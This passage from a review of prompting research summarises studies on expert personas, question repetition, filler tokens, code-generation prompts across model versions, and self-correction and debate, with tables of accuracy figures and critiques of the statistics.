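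Letting the model choose its own expert role can also lower accuracy. Khan and colleagues asked each model 100 times which expert would suit a test and used its most frequent answer as the role. On AQuA, GPT-4.1 scored 68.5% with the role it had chosen, compared with 80.3% with no role. Xiao and colleagues found that having a second model pick from a shortlist of specialists worked better than choosing by similarity of wording alone, but overall no better than leaving the role out.

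Whether a role helps seems to depend more on what the user wants from the answer than on the job title, since roles helped slightly with advice and hurt explanations. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that expert personas usually helped or made no difference, a more favorable result than Zheng and colleagues'. It also found that irrelevant details in the persona, such as a name or a color, often lowered performance, even on the largest models it tested.

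## Repeating the question and adding filler text

The techniques covered so far mostly helped older models more than newer ones, or never helped much. Meaningless filler text, by contrast, did little for most models of 2023 but makes several later ones more accurate when they have to answer without writing out any reasoning. Repeating the question has had more mixed results, with modest gains on some early models and larger gains on some later ones.

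### Why a second copy can help

A language model processes a prompt from beginning to end, using only earlier tokens as context for each token. Suppose a prompt lists fifty names and then asks for the 25th. The model processes the names before it reaches the question, so it cannot use the question when processing them. If the prompt then repeats the list and the question, the model can use the first copy of the question when processing the second list.

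Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* by adding "Read the question again:" and a second copy of the question. They used two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and the slightly later ChatGPT, with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the average change in points over seven arithmetic tests.

| Model | Without the step-by-step request | With it |
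|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | +3.8 | +2.2 |
| ChatGPT | −0.2 | +1.6 |

Re-reading raised 27 of 28 scores across arithmetic, common sense and symbolic puzzles on the older model, and 20 of 28 on ChatGPT. Most of the losses came when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, though Xu and colleagues note that ChatGPT wrote out its steps on some of those tests anyway. They suspect that the extra instruction disrupted a behavior the model had learned in training. The largest loss, 4.3 points on AQuA, amounts to only 11 questions and could be due to chance.

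Accuracy was usually highest when the prompt stated the question twice, and it fell after two or three repetitions. Xu and colleagues suggest that training text often repeats a question once but rarely many times, and that a model shown many copies may start repeating the question.

### Repetition with and without reasoning

The later retest of six short additions found clear gains from repetition on only two of its models. *Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2024) found no significant gain. It tested five models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, on three reading-comprehension sets, with each question appearing one, three or five times. The largest gain was 6 points, for Llama 3.1 8B when it answered without seeing the passage.

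With 500 questions per set, the study could easily have missed a gain of 2 or 3 points. It also mostly repeated only the question, after the passage, so the model processed the passage only once. One condition put the question both before and after the passage, which should have let the model use the question while processing the passage, but that didn't help either. One pass through the passage may have been enough for these models to find the answer, since most scored above 90% on one of the three sets.

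*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (December 2025) reports much better results from repeating the entire prompt. The researchers tested seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek in February and March 2025, and told them not to reason. Repetition produced a significant gain in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and no significant losses. The threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only three or four gains and about as many losses.

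Half of the 70 combinations had a design that favoured repetition. In 21, the answer options came before the question, so the model processed them without the question as context. Another 14 used two tasks that the researchers invented to show the technique's usefulness. One was the list of fifty names, where repetition raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21% to 97%. The gains were smaller on multiple-choice tests that put the question first, which is the usual order.

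When the researchers asked the same models to think step by step, repeating the question gave 5 significant gains, 1 loss and 22 ties. They attribute this to written reasoning often beginning with a restatement of part of the question, so the model makes the second copy itself. They also observe that reasoning models often learn to restate the question during reinforcement learning. If so, training now teaches models this technique as well as step-by-step reasoning, although the paper gives no figures for how often models restate the question. Restating may not be necessary, because everything a model writes comes after the question and can draw on all of it.

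Five gains in 28 are still more than the one or two expected by chance, so a small benefit may remain. Repetition lengthens the prompt but not the reply, and models process a prompt much faster than they write, so it barely affected response times except on very long prompts to Claude.

### Filler text on early models

Filler tokens are text that carries no information about the problem, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, placed between the question and the answer. If they improve accuracy, the improvement can't come from the text's content. Wei and colleagues tried dots in 2022 and found hardly any benefit.

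Experiments in 2023 by Lanham and colleagues and others gave similar results. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) summarizes these experiments as showing that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered immediately. In one of them, though, GPT-4 gained about 10 points on GSM8K but showed no clear improvement on three other kinds of mathematical problem.

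Pfau and colleagues then showed that filler can help in principle. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use what the layer below computed at earlier positions. Extra tokens therefore let the model do more computation in parallel, but they don't allow a longer chain of dependent steps. Chain of thought does, because the model can build on results it has already written.

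The test problem suits this kind of parallel work. The model receives a list of number tuples and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero, counting only the last digit of each sum. Each filler position can add a different pair of tuples, and the next layer can check whether any remaining tuple brings the total to zero. A small model with 34 million weights, trained from scratch on lists of 12 tuples, scored 100% with filler. Without filler it scored 66%, which is close to guessing.

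The ability was hard to learn, however. Training on filler alone left accuracy at about 71% on a slightly longer version of the problem, no better than answering immediately. The model learned to use the dots only when its training also included written solutions that split the problem into independent parts. Training on solutions where each step builds on the last, as ordinary explanations usually do, didn't transfer to filler. Pfau and colleagues therefore left open whether large models would learn the skill from natural text.

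### Greenblatt's experiments

By late 2025, some large models had learned to use filler text or repeats of the question. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested models from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The prompt contained ten solved examples and told the model to give only a number. For Claude models, Greenblatt also began the reply with "Answer:" so that the model had to continue with the answer.

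One test used 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from American middle-school contests and Hungarian high-school ones. Greenblatt avoided the usual competition sets because Opus 4.5 got 80 to 90% of them right without reasoning, regardless of their difficulty, which suggests that it had memorized answers. On the new set, Opus 4.5 scored 45% with the plain question and 51% with either five copies of the problem or filler that counted to 300. Both gains were statistically significant in paired tests (p < 0.000001).

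The other test used generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. The table gives accuracy with one copy of the problem, with ten copies, and with filler text counting to 100.

| Model | One copy | Ten copies | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.8% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.3% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% | 13.5% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
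| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0% | 54.7% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |

Among OpenAI's models, the gain from repetition appears only with GPT-5.2. GPT-4 gained nothing from either method on the competition problems, so its earlier improvement on GSM8K was not general. Anthropic's models benefited sooner. Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, was the first to show a measurable gain from repetition, rising from 19.2% to 21.9% on the competition problems. With about twenty models tested, a gain that small could be chance, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rise from 20.9% to 26.1% a few months later is too large to be chance.

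A model's ability seems to matter more than its release date. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from late 2025, had no significant gain on either test. Greenblatt suggests that models start to benefit from repetition at a fairly sharp threshold of ability, above which the benefit is roughly constant. He estimates that repetition lets a model solve problems that take a strong high-school student about 1.3 times as long as those it can solve without repetition. The threshold isn't exact, since GPT-4o gained nothing even though its baseline on the competition problems was close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

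Repetition and filler worked about equally well on the strongest Claude models, but repetition was more reliable on weaker ones. On arithmetic, GPT-5.2 gained 8.3 points from repetition and an insignificant 1.2 from filler. Repeating the problem gives the model extra positions, as filler does, but also a chance to process the problem again. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* also tested padding the prompt with periods to the same length as the repeated prompt and found no benefit on its seven models, most of them weaker than the best ones here.

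Gemini 3 Pro lost 21 points with filler, which is hard to explain as a failure of arithmetic because filler raised its score on the competition problems by 7 points. The filler may have disturbed the way it answered. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports a similar effect in Qwen3.5-397B. When the filler was a list of animals or fruits, the model's accuracy on multiplication fell from 90.6% to zero because it produced very long output instead of short answers.

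Filler is not a substitute for reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems when Greenblatt let it reason at length. The experiments also can't rule out that the gains are limited to arithmetic, which plays some part in most of these problems.

### Extra computation or a signal to be accurate

The proposed explanation is that the extra positions let the model compute in parallel, as Pfau and colleagues demonstrated in a small model. To work out (23 × 4) + (17 × 5), for example, a model could calculate the two products at different positions, then add them when it answers.

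A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested a simpler explanation. The prompt included a statement that the filler would "give you extra space to process the problem", which could have helped by itself if it signaled that a correct answer was expected. Greenblatt tested this on Opus 4.5 with the competition problems.

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% |
| Filler, described as extra space | 51.1% |
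| Filler, described as a distraction | 51.1% |
| Filler, not described | 50.4% |
| Extra space promised, but no filler | 45.8% |

The filler helped regardless of how the prompt described it, and the description alone did almost nothing. The type of filler mattered little for this model too, since dots and Latin placeholder text worked about as well as counting.

Changing the position of the filler is another way to test why it helps. A model can't use filler to work on a question it hasn't read yet, but a general signal to be careful should help whether it comes before or after the question. Baherwani and colleagues repeated the word "pause" before or after four-digit multiplication questions. Opus 4.5 scored 71.8% without filler, 73.4% with it before the question and 80.7% with it after.

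*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined the internal values of two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One of its questions asks for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The paper used a standard method that translates a model's internal values at any position into the token they most resemble. At the filler dots after such questions, this method tended to show one of the two numbers at the early dots, the other at later dots, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, the two numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing.

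To test whether the model uses the numbers found at the dots, the researchers ran pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, such as the age at which Mozart died, and copied the internal values at the dots from one run into the other. In 13% of cases, the model then gave the other question's answer. Even when it didn't, that answer typically rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidates. This is strong evidence that the dots hold part of the calculation, at least on problems that split into such simple pieces.

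It may not be the whole explanation, though. On multiplication without worked examples, filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. Much of that gain remained when Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from drawing on anything earlier in the prompt, which meant the model couldn't use those positions to work on the problem. They suggest the filler may have changed how the model distributes its attention, or had an effect simply by moving the answer further from the question.

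### Tests on models from 2026

Baherwani and colleagues also tested 13 models with ten worked examples and filler that counted to 100. The table shows the accuracy of seven of these models before and after adding the filler.

| Model | Arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% → 26.2% | 33.2% → 30.9% |
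| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% → 99.9% | 98.5% → 100.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% → 22.8% | 92.0% → 95.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% → 12.6% | 31.5% → 35.8% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |

The arithmetic problems followed Greenblatt's design, and Opus 4.5 gained 11.2 points, close to the 11.9 he found. Few gains in this literature have been replicated so closely on the same model by a different group.

The gains in the other rows don't increase steadily from one model to the next. GLM-4.7 gained 4.3 points on multiplication, while its successor GLM-5 lost 3.0. GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve on either task, so these tests can't show how much filler would help it on problems that are hard for it.

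The largest gain in the study, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is probably inflated. Anthropic no longer lets users write the start of this model's reply, and with the filler prompt the model wrote out its reasoning about 90% of the time. The researchers discarded those replies, which left mostly easier problems. When they discarded Opus 4.5's replies in the same way, it scored 67.4%, compared with 57.0% when they prevented it from reasoning.

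The effect of filler also depends heavily on the task. DeepSeek V3 showed no significant gain from filler on Greenblatt's arithmetic, but Brauer and colleagues found that filler raised its accuracy from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, gained nothing on arithmetic in the table above, but with its reasoning suppressed, filler raised its accuracy on the equations from 31% to 46%. Finding no gain on one kind of problem is therefore weak evidence that a model can't use filler.

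How models acquire this ability is unclear. Baherwani and colleagues tried to strengthen it in Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning. The model developed strong preferences for certain kinds of filler and got better at the task, but answering with filler had no lasting advantage over answering without it.

For users, most of these gains disappear once the model can reason in writing. Images may be an exception. Prompts usually put the image before the question, so the question can't affect how the model processes the image, and written reasoning afterwards can't change that. In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated both the image and the question in prompts that allowed reasoning. Average accuracy over 12 tests rose by 1.7 points for GPT-5.4 mini, 1.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.1 for Gemini 3 Flash, and all three gains were statistically significant.

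On open models, repeating both the image and the text helped about as much whether or not the model reasoned first, while repeating only the text helped less when the model reasoned first. For some models, replacing the second copy of the image with a blank image still improved results on reasoning tests, much as filler dots do in text. Zhang and colleagues also report average gains of 1.6 to 4.0 points on newer open models, including Qwen3.8-27B in four reasoning modes.

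## Code-generation prompts across three pairs of model versions

Much of the evidence comes from comparing papers that used different tests and prompt wordings. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, an August 2026 study from the University of Rostock, gave the same prompts to an older and a newer model from each of three families. The task was to write a single Python function, which is a much smaller job than the repository-wide edits coding agents make. The paper's counts of solved functions only weakly support its conclusion that techniques age differently across families, fading on GPT models but still helping Qwen models.

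### Design of the Rostock study

The tasks come from a dataset of functions in open-source projects, which Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024) built for *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*. The model receives a short description, such as "Convert nanoseconds to a time in fixed format", and succeeds if the function it writes passes a set of tests. Many of the functions rely on other code in the same project, which the model doesn't see.

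The Rostock researchers compared a plain request with four techniques. The first added two examples of an input and the correct output, and the second told the model to explain its answer step by step. The third, contrastive chain of thought, combined the step-by-step instruction with two correct examples and two wrong explanations. The researchers made the wrong explanations by shuffling the variables, numbers and function names in correct ones. The fourth technique told the model to express its reasoning steps as code.

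The pairs were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Qwen2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and Mistral 7B and Mistral Large. All six models date from 2024 or earlier because the researchers accepted only models whose training data ended before the benchmark behind the tasks came out in February 2024. This rule reduced the risk that a model had seen the answers, but it also excludes nearly every model in use today.

The researchers ran each prompt three times. Of the 221 tasks, they removed three because of faulty examples and another 23 because at least one reply contained no usable code or had similar problems, leaving 195.

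### Gains in functions solved

The paper reports each gain as a percentage of the baseline, which makes the gains look large. When GPT-3.5 went from 82 solved functions to 91, the paper lists a gain of 11%, but the score rose by 4.6 percentage points. The table gives the number of functions solved with the plain request, then the change with each technique, averaged over the three runs.

| Model | Plain request | Two examples | Step by step | Contrastive | Reasoning in code |
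|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | +8.3 | −1.0 | +6.7 | −6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | +2.3 | −1.7 | +7.7 | −2.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | −4.0 | −2.3 | −3.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | +1.7 | −1.0 | +4.7 | −1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.7 | +7.3 | +6.7 | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 79.3 | +9.3 | −3.0 | +9.7 | −3.3 |

On the GPT models, only including two examples in the prompt clearly lost value. The contrastive prompt helped GPT-4o slightly more than GPT-3.5. The step-by-step instruction had already failed to help GPT-3.5, and reasoning in code did less harm on GPT-4o. Only one technique out of four therefore supports the claim that newer GPT models benefit less from structured prompts. Both models left more than 110 functions unsolved, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain the decline.

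The paper also says that Qwen models continue to benefit substantially from examples and contrastive prompts. But Qwen2 gained essentially nothing from any technique, so there was no earlier benefit to continue. Examples hurt Qwen2 and were roughly neutral for Qwen2.5, and the contrastive prompt began to help only with Qwen2.5, though these changes may not be real.

It is unclear how much the wrong explanations contribute, because the contrastive prompt also includes correct examples. With the contrastive prompt, GPT-4o solved about five more functions than with the two examples alone, and Qwen2.5 solved three more, but GPT-3.5 solved two fewer and Mistral 7B three fewer. The study did not test a prompt with the examples and the step-by-step instruction but without the wrong explanations, so even GPT-4o's gain could have another cause.

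### Whether ageing depends on the family

The paper reports no significance tests. If the two scores are treated as unpaired, a difference on 195 tasks has to be at least about 19 functions to be significant, and the largest gain in the table is under 10. The paper doesn't give the counts needed for a more sensitive paired test.

The drop in the gain on the GPT models, from about eight functions to two, is even harder to establish. Even in the most favorable case, where the examples never made either model fail a function it would otherwise have solved, the drop would fall just short of significance if the two gains were independent. The three runs don't help much, since they repeat the same tasks, but they do show how much a score can move by chance. With the plain request, Qwen2.5 solved 69, 74 and 75 functions.

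The results are more convincing together than individually. Examples and the contrastive prompt each helped five of the six models. This is reasonable evidence that such prompts help somewhat on tasks of this kind, but it isn't evidence that their value depends on the model family.

Because the study has only one pair per family, it also can't separate the effect of the family from other differences within the pair. Mistral Large has about 123 billion weights, more than 17 times as many as Mistral 7B. The step-by-step instruction helped the small model and slightly hurt the large one, which could be an effect of size. The researchers also wrapped the small model's prompts in special instruction markers, but not the large model's. The two Qwen models are the same size, so they make the cleanest comparison.

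Khojah and colleagues provide some evidence that the effects of prompting techniques do not fade in later GPT models. They ran their prompts on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as well as on GPT-4o and other newer models, and report that the techniques had broadly similar effects on the older models, although significance levels varied.

### The same prompts on the same model

Both groups tested GPT-4o on the same 195 tasks, so their results can be compared directly. With the plain request, GPT-4o scored 47.7% in the original study and 42.3% in the Rostock rerun. With two examples, it scored 51.6% and 43.6%. The examples added 3.9 points in the original study and 1.3 in the rerun.

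That is a fall from about 7.6 functions to 2.3 with no change of model. The supposed ageing effect, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, was a fall from 8.3 functions to 2.3. If the Rostock researchers had reproduced the original gain for GPT-4o, they would have found hardly any fall between the two models.

The cause of the gap is unknown. The Rostock researchers suggest that their scores were lower partly because they used different Mistral models and left out a successful technique, but neither difference can affect a comparison limited to GPT-4o and identical techniques. They limited replies to 1,024 tokens and accessed GPT-4o through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to model providers, while Khojah and colleagues used OpenAI's own interface. OpenAI may also have changed the model between the two studies.

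In the original study, GPT-4o's total across all 7,072 prompts varied between runs by about 12 functions, or 0.2 points, but the rerun scored 6.5 points lower on average. An error bar based on repeated runs within one laboratory therefore greatly understates how much a result may change when someone else tries to reproduce it.

Software research that uses commercial language models is often hard to reproduce. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Fucci, 2025) describes an attempt to reproduce 18 studies that used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five were complete enough to run, and none of those could be fully reproduced.

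### Prompts that supply missing information

Khojah and colleagues tested every combination of five techniques, which made 32 prompts for each task. Adding the function's signature, a line that gives its name and inputs, helped most. GPT-4o scored 47.5% with the plain request and 57.5% with the best combination, the signature and two examples. The step-by-step instruction, a list of available packages and a software-developer persona had no significant effect on correctness. The persona, which described someone who writes clean and simple code, led to slightly cleaner code.

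Without the signature, models often got the number or order of inputs wrong. Better training can't reliably fix this, because it doesn't supply the names and ordering that an unfamiliar project uses. The signature therefore seems more likely to stay useful than a request to think carefully. The Rostock researchers dropped it to make room for other techniques, so they didn't test its value on successive versions.

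In *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about feedback from running code. They tested methods developed mostly for GPT-3.5 on GPT-4o and o1-mini, a small reasoning model. The method AgentCoder uses separate model calls to design tests and write the program, then runs the tests and returns the errors for correction. LDB runs the program in small blocks and shows the model the intermediate values. The table gives the results on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

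| Method | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 90.4% | 93.9% |
| Chain of thought | 91.5% | 94.1% |
| AgentCoder | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| AgentCoder without test feedback | 87.8% | 89.6% |
| LDB | 94.5% | 96.3% |
| LDB without test feedback | 91.5% | 94.4% |

Without the feedback, AgentCoder did worse than the plain request on both models, and LDB lost most of its gain. With feedback, LDB removed 43% of GPT-4o's errors and 39% of o1-mini's, so its gain in points was smaller on o1-mini mostly because the baseline was higher. AgentCoder's benefit shrank much more, from 61% of GPT-4o's errors to 20% of o1-mini's. These percentages are based on few problems, though, and AgentCoder's gain on o1-mini was only two problems.

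OpenAI prevented o1-mini from writing out its reasoning on request, so Wang and colleagues gave it reasoning written by GPT-4o. The chain-of-thought row therefore doesn't show whether o1-mini benefits from being asked to reason.

Formatting explains some of the other gains. Nearly 40% of o1-mini's failures with the plain request were replies that the scoring program couldn't process. That is about four problems, as many as LDB gained, so part of LDB's gain may have come from fixing the format. Formatting mattered more when the models translated Python into Java. GPT-4o scored zero with the plain request and 77.6% with one example, because without the example it tended to return a whole class when the tests required a single function. The same example raised o1-mini from 8.5% to 80.3%. The gain therefore survived in a reasoning model, but it came from showing the models the required format,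 and one sentence describing that format might have worked as well.

When the models wrote short comments describing existing code, all five prompting techniques raised the ratings of GPT-4o's comments and lowered those of o1-mini's, for both Java and Python. A language model gave the ratings, so this shows a reversal in judged quality, not in correctness.

### GPT-5 and newer Qwen models

The newest models in these coding studies are from 2025. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models up to GPT-5 on six sets of Python problems. The table shows average accuracy with a plain request, then the change in points from adding "Let's think step by step" or a written plan.

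| Model | Plain request | Step-by-step phrase | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.7% | +0.7 | +9.5 |
| GPT-5 | 59.8% | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 56.8% | −1.7 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 56.9% | −4.6 | +3.1 |

The Rostock paper's list of averages swaps GPT-3.5's first two figures, so the table uses averages recalculated from its six separate scores. The phrase raised GPT-3.5's average by less than a point and lowered the other three, so on these coding tasks there was almost no gain that could have disappeared with GPT-5. The gain from the plans seems to have shrunk between GPT versions and grown between Qwen versions, as the paper claims. The smaller gain on GPT-5 doesn't show that planning has become less useful, though, because GPT-5-mini wrote the plans for all the models. GPT-3.5 was getting help from a much stronger model, and GPT-5 from a smaller version of itself.

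GPT-5's average also hides a large gain on the hardest algorithmic problems. On MHPP, a set of 210 such problems, the plan raised GPT-5's score from 57.1% to 68.1%, and every other model in the study gained at least as much. GPT-5 lost 2 to 3 points on two easier sets, which lowered its average.

On problems in 12 programming languages, plans raised GPT-3.5's score by 16 points but lowered GPT-5's by about 2, while both Qwen models gained about 6 points. Reasoning training and model family could explain this contrast equally well, since GPT-5 reasons before it answers and the two Qwen models don't. Preet and colleagues found a similar divide on multiple-choice tests.

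Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, had each model plan its program in pseudocode before writing it. On MHPP, this lowered GPT-5-mini's score from 55.2% to 49.0% and GPT-5-nano's from 21.9% to 17.6%. Neither loss would be significant in an unpaired test. Across all the models they compared, the difference between writing pseudocode and answering directly was not significant either (p = 0.705). Liu and colleagues still reject the hypothesis of no difference because the effects vary between models, but chance would also produce some variation.

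For one older model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, an incidental change to the prompt raised the score more than pseudocode did. Pseudocode raised the model's MHPP score from 26.2% to 27.6%. Without pseudocode, a note that the task description might contain typos or rewording raised it from 26.2% to 32.4%, although the descriptions in this test contained neither.

Jin and colleagues tested the same model on MHPP and got 8.6% with a plain request. Their plans raised that to 37.1%, a gain of 28.6 points. The gain would have been 11 points, about the same as GPT-5's, if measured from the 26.2% that Liu and colleagues found.

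## Self-correction and debate between copies of a model

In the coding studies, feedback from running a program still helped newer models. Other techniques have the model review its own answer, or have several copies of it compare answers, without running anything or looking anything up. Both became popular in 2023, with large reported gains. Much of the gain disappears when ordinary prompting gets the same information and amount of computing.

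### How a model revises its own answer

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model to write, criticize and revise. The model first writes an answer. It then receives a second prompt containing the request and the answer, and writes specific criticism, for example that a program is slow because it adds numbers one by one when a formula would do. In response to a third prompt, it revises the answer to address the criticism. The last two steps repeat up to four times, and each revision prompt includes the earlier drafts and criticisms. The table shows scores for ordinary and revised answers.

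| Task | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in a conversation | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Text that must use up to 30 given concepts | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| Making programs faster | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

The conversation scores measure judges' preferences, not accuracy. The judges chose between an ordinary reply and a revised one, so each pair of scores adds up to 100. They preferred GPT-4's revised reply about three times out of four.

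Revision added almost nothing in mathematics because the model rarely detected its mistakes. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source indicated whether the answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar loop for tasks that allow several attempts. An evaluator decides whether each attempt succeeded. After a failure, the model writes a short note about what went wrong, and the program adds the note to the next prompt. In a simulated household, the model failed to examine a mug under a desk lamp, wrote that it should have looked for the lamp first, and succeeded on its second attempt.

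For programming tasks, the model wrote its own tests and the evaluator ran them. This raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval from 80.1% to 91.0%, but lowered it from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. The loop stops as soon as a program passes the model's tests, and those tests were less reliable on MBPP, where 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

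On 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the accuracy of GPT-4 with access to Wikipedia rose from 39% to 51%. The evaluator compared each answer with the correct one, which a user with a new question can't do.

### Revision without the correct answers

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, measured how much the gains from self-correction depended on access to the correct answers. In Reflexion and another early study, the program stopped asking for revisions once the answer was right, so revision could fix a wrong answer but never change a right one. Huang and colleagues reproduced the gains under this rule, then let the model decide whether to keep its answer. The table shows the results after up to two rounds of revision.

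| Model and test | First answer | Stops when correct | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Random guessing would account for most of the gain on CommonsenseQA, where each question has five options. A program that replaced every wrong answer with a random choice from the untried options would fix a quarter of GPT-3.5's original errors in the first round and another quarter of the original errors in the second, raising accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9% without any reasoning.

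When GPT-3.5 had to judge its own answers, it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it told the model to "find problems with your answer". Huang and colleagues tried three wordings that were more neutral on GPT-4 Turbo. After two rounds of revision, its GSM8K score was 90% or 91%, compared with 91.5% for its first answers. With 200 questions, that difference is well within the noise, so revision didn't help this model but didn't clearly harm it either. Llama 2 70B, a weaker model, fell from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5% with the same wordings.

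A poor first prompt explains at least one of Self-Refine's larger gains. The task was to write a text using all the given concepts, but the first prompt didn't clearly state that every concept had to be included. The feedback prompt asked which ones were missing. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, ChatGPT included 81.8% of the concepts in its first draft, compared with 67.0% after revision in the original study. Revising the new draft lowered the score to 75.1%.

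These experiments mostly concern reasoning. Huang and colleagues accept that revision may still improve style or safety, because a model can often detect an inappropriate reply even when it can't detect an error in its own argument.

### What reinforcement learning changed

According to Huang and colleagues, self-correction failed because models couldn't judge whether their reasoning was right. Reinforcement learning can improve that judgment because it favors attempts where the model reconsiders and ends up with the right answer over those where it abandons a right answer. Training can legitimately use the correct answers, since the model doesn't need them afterward.

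*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models to correct their own answers over several turns. Reasoning models such as o1 also learn to check their work within a single reply. In that sense, models now learn in training what Self-Refine's second and third prompts were meant to make them do.

It is less clear how well models now correct themselves when asked. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) studied small models with and without reasoning training. In both groups, accuracy was lower when self-correction went beyond a certain length, though harder questions may lead to longer corrections.

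*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports a better result. Models that revised their answers alone scored well above their single-answer baseline. A control condition with noise also beat the baseline, so the benefit may come from several more attempts rather than from finding mistakes. *AhaPro* (November 2026), a benchmark of rebus puzzles, still describes unaided self-correction as unreliable, but it cites the 2023 experiments as evidence. None of these studies settles whether asking one of the strongest reasoning models to review its answer improves on the checking it already does.

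### How copies of a model debate

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had several copies of a model answer the same question independently. Each copy then received the others' answers and generated an updated one, and this step could repeat. One example asked for the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answered 225 and another 595, the correct total. After receiving the other's solution, the first copy changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595.

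Most of the experiments used three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds.

| Test | One answer | Vote over three answers | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| MMLU | 63.9% | – | 71.1% |
| Facts in biographies | 66.0% | – | 73.8% |

Debate sometimes reached the right answer when every copy had started with a wrong one, which a vote can't do. Its lead over voting on GSM8K could be chance, because it comes from only 100 questions. Its lead of nearly 13 points on arithmetic is less likely to be chance, but the debate generated twice as many answers as the vote.

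### Debate and voting at equal cost

When three copies of a model debate by each answering once and revising once, they produce six answers, so a fair test compares debate with a majority vote over six independent answers. Du and colleagues count the first answers as round one, but Huang and colleagues count only the revisions, so two rounds in their paper means nine answers. Huang and colleagues ran both debate and majority voting on all 1,319 GSM8K questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

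| Answers per question | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% | – |
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

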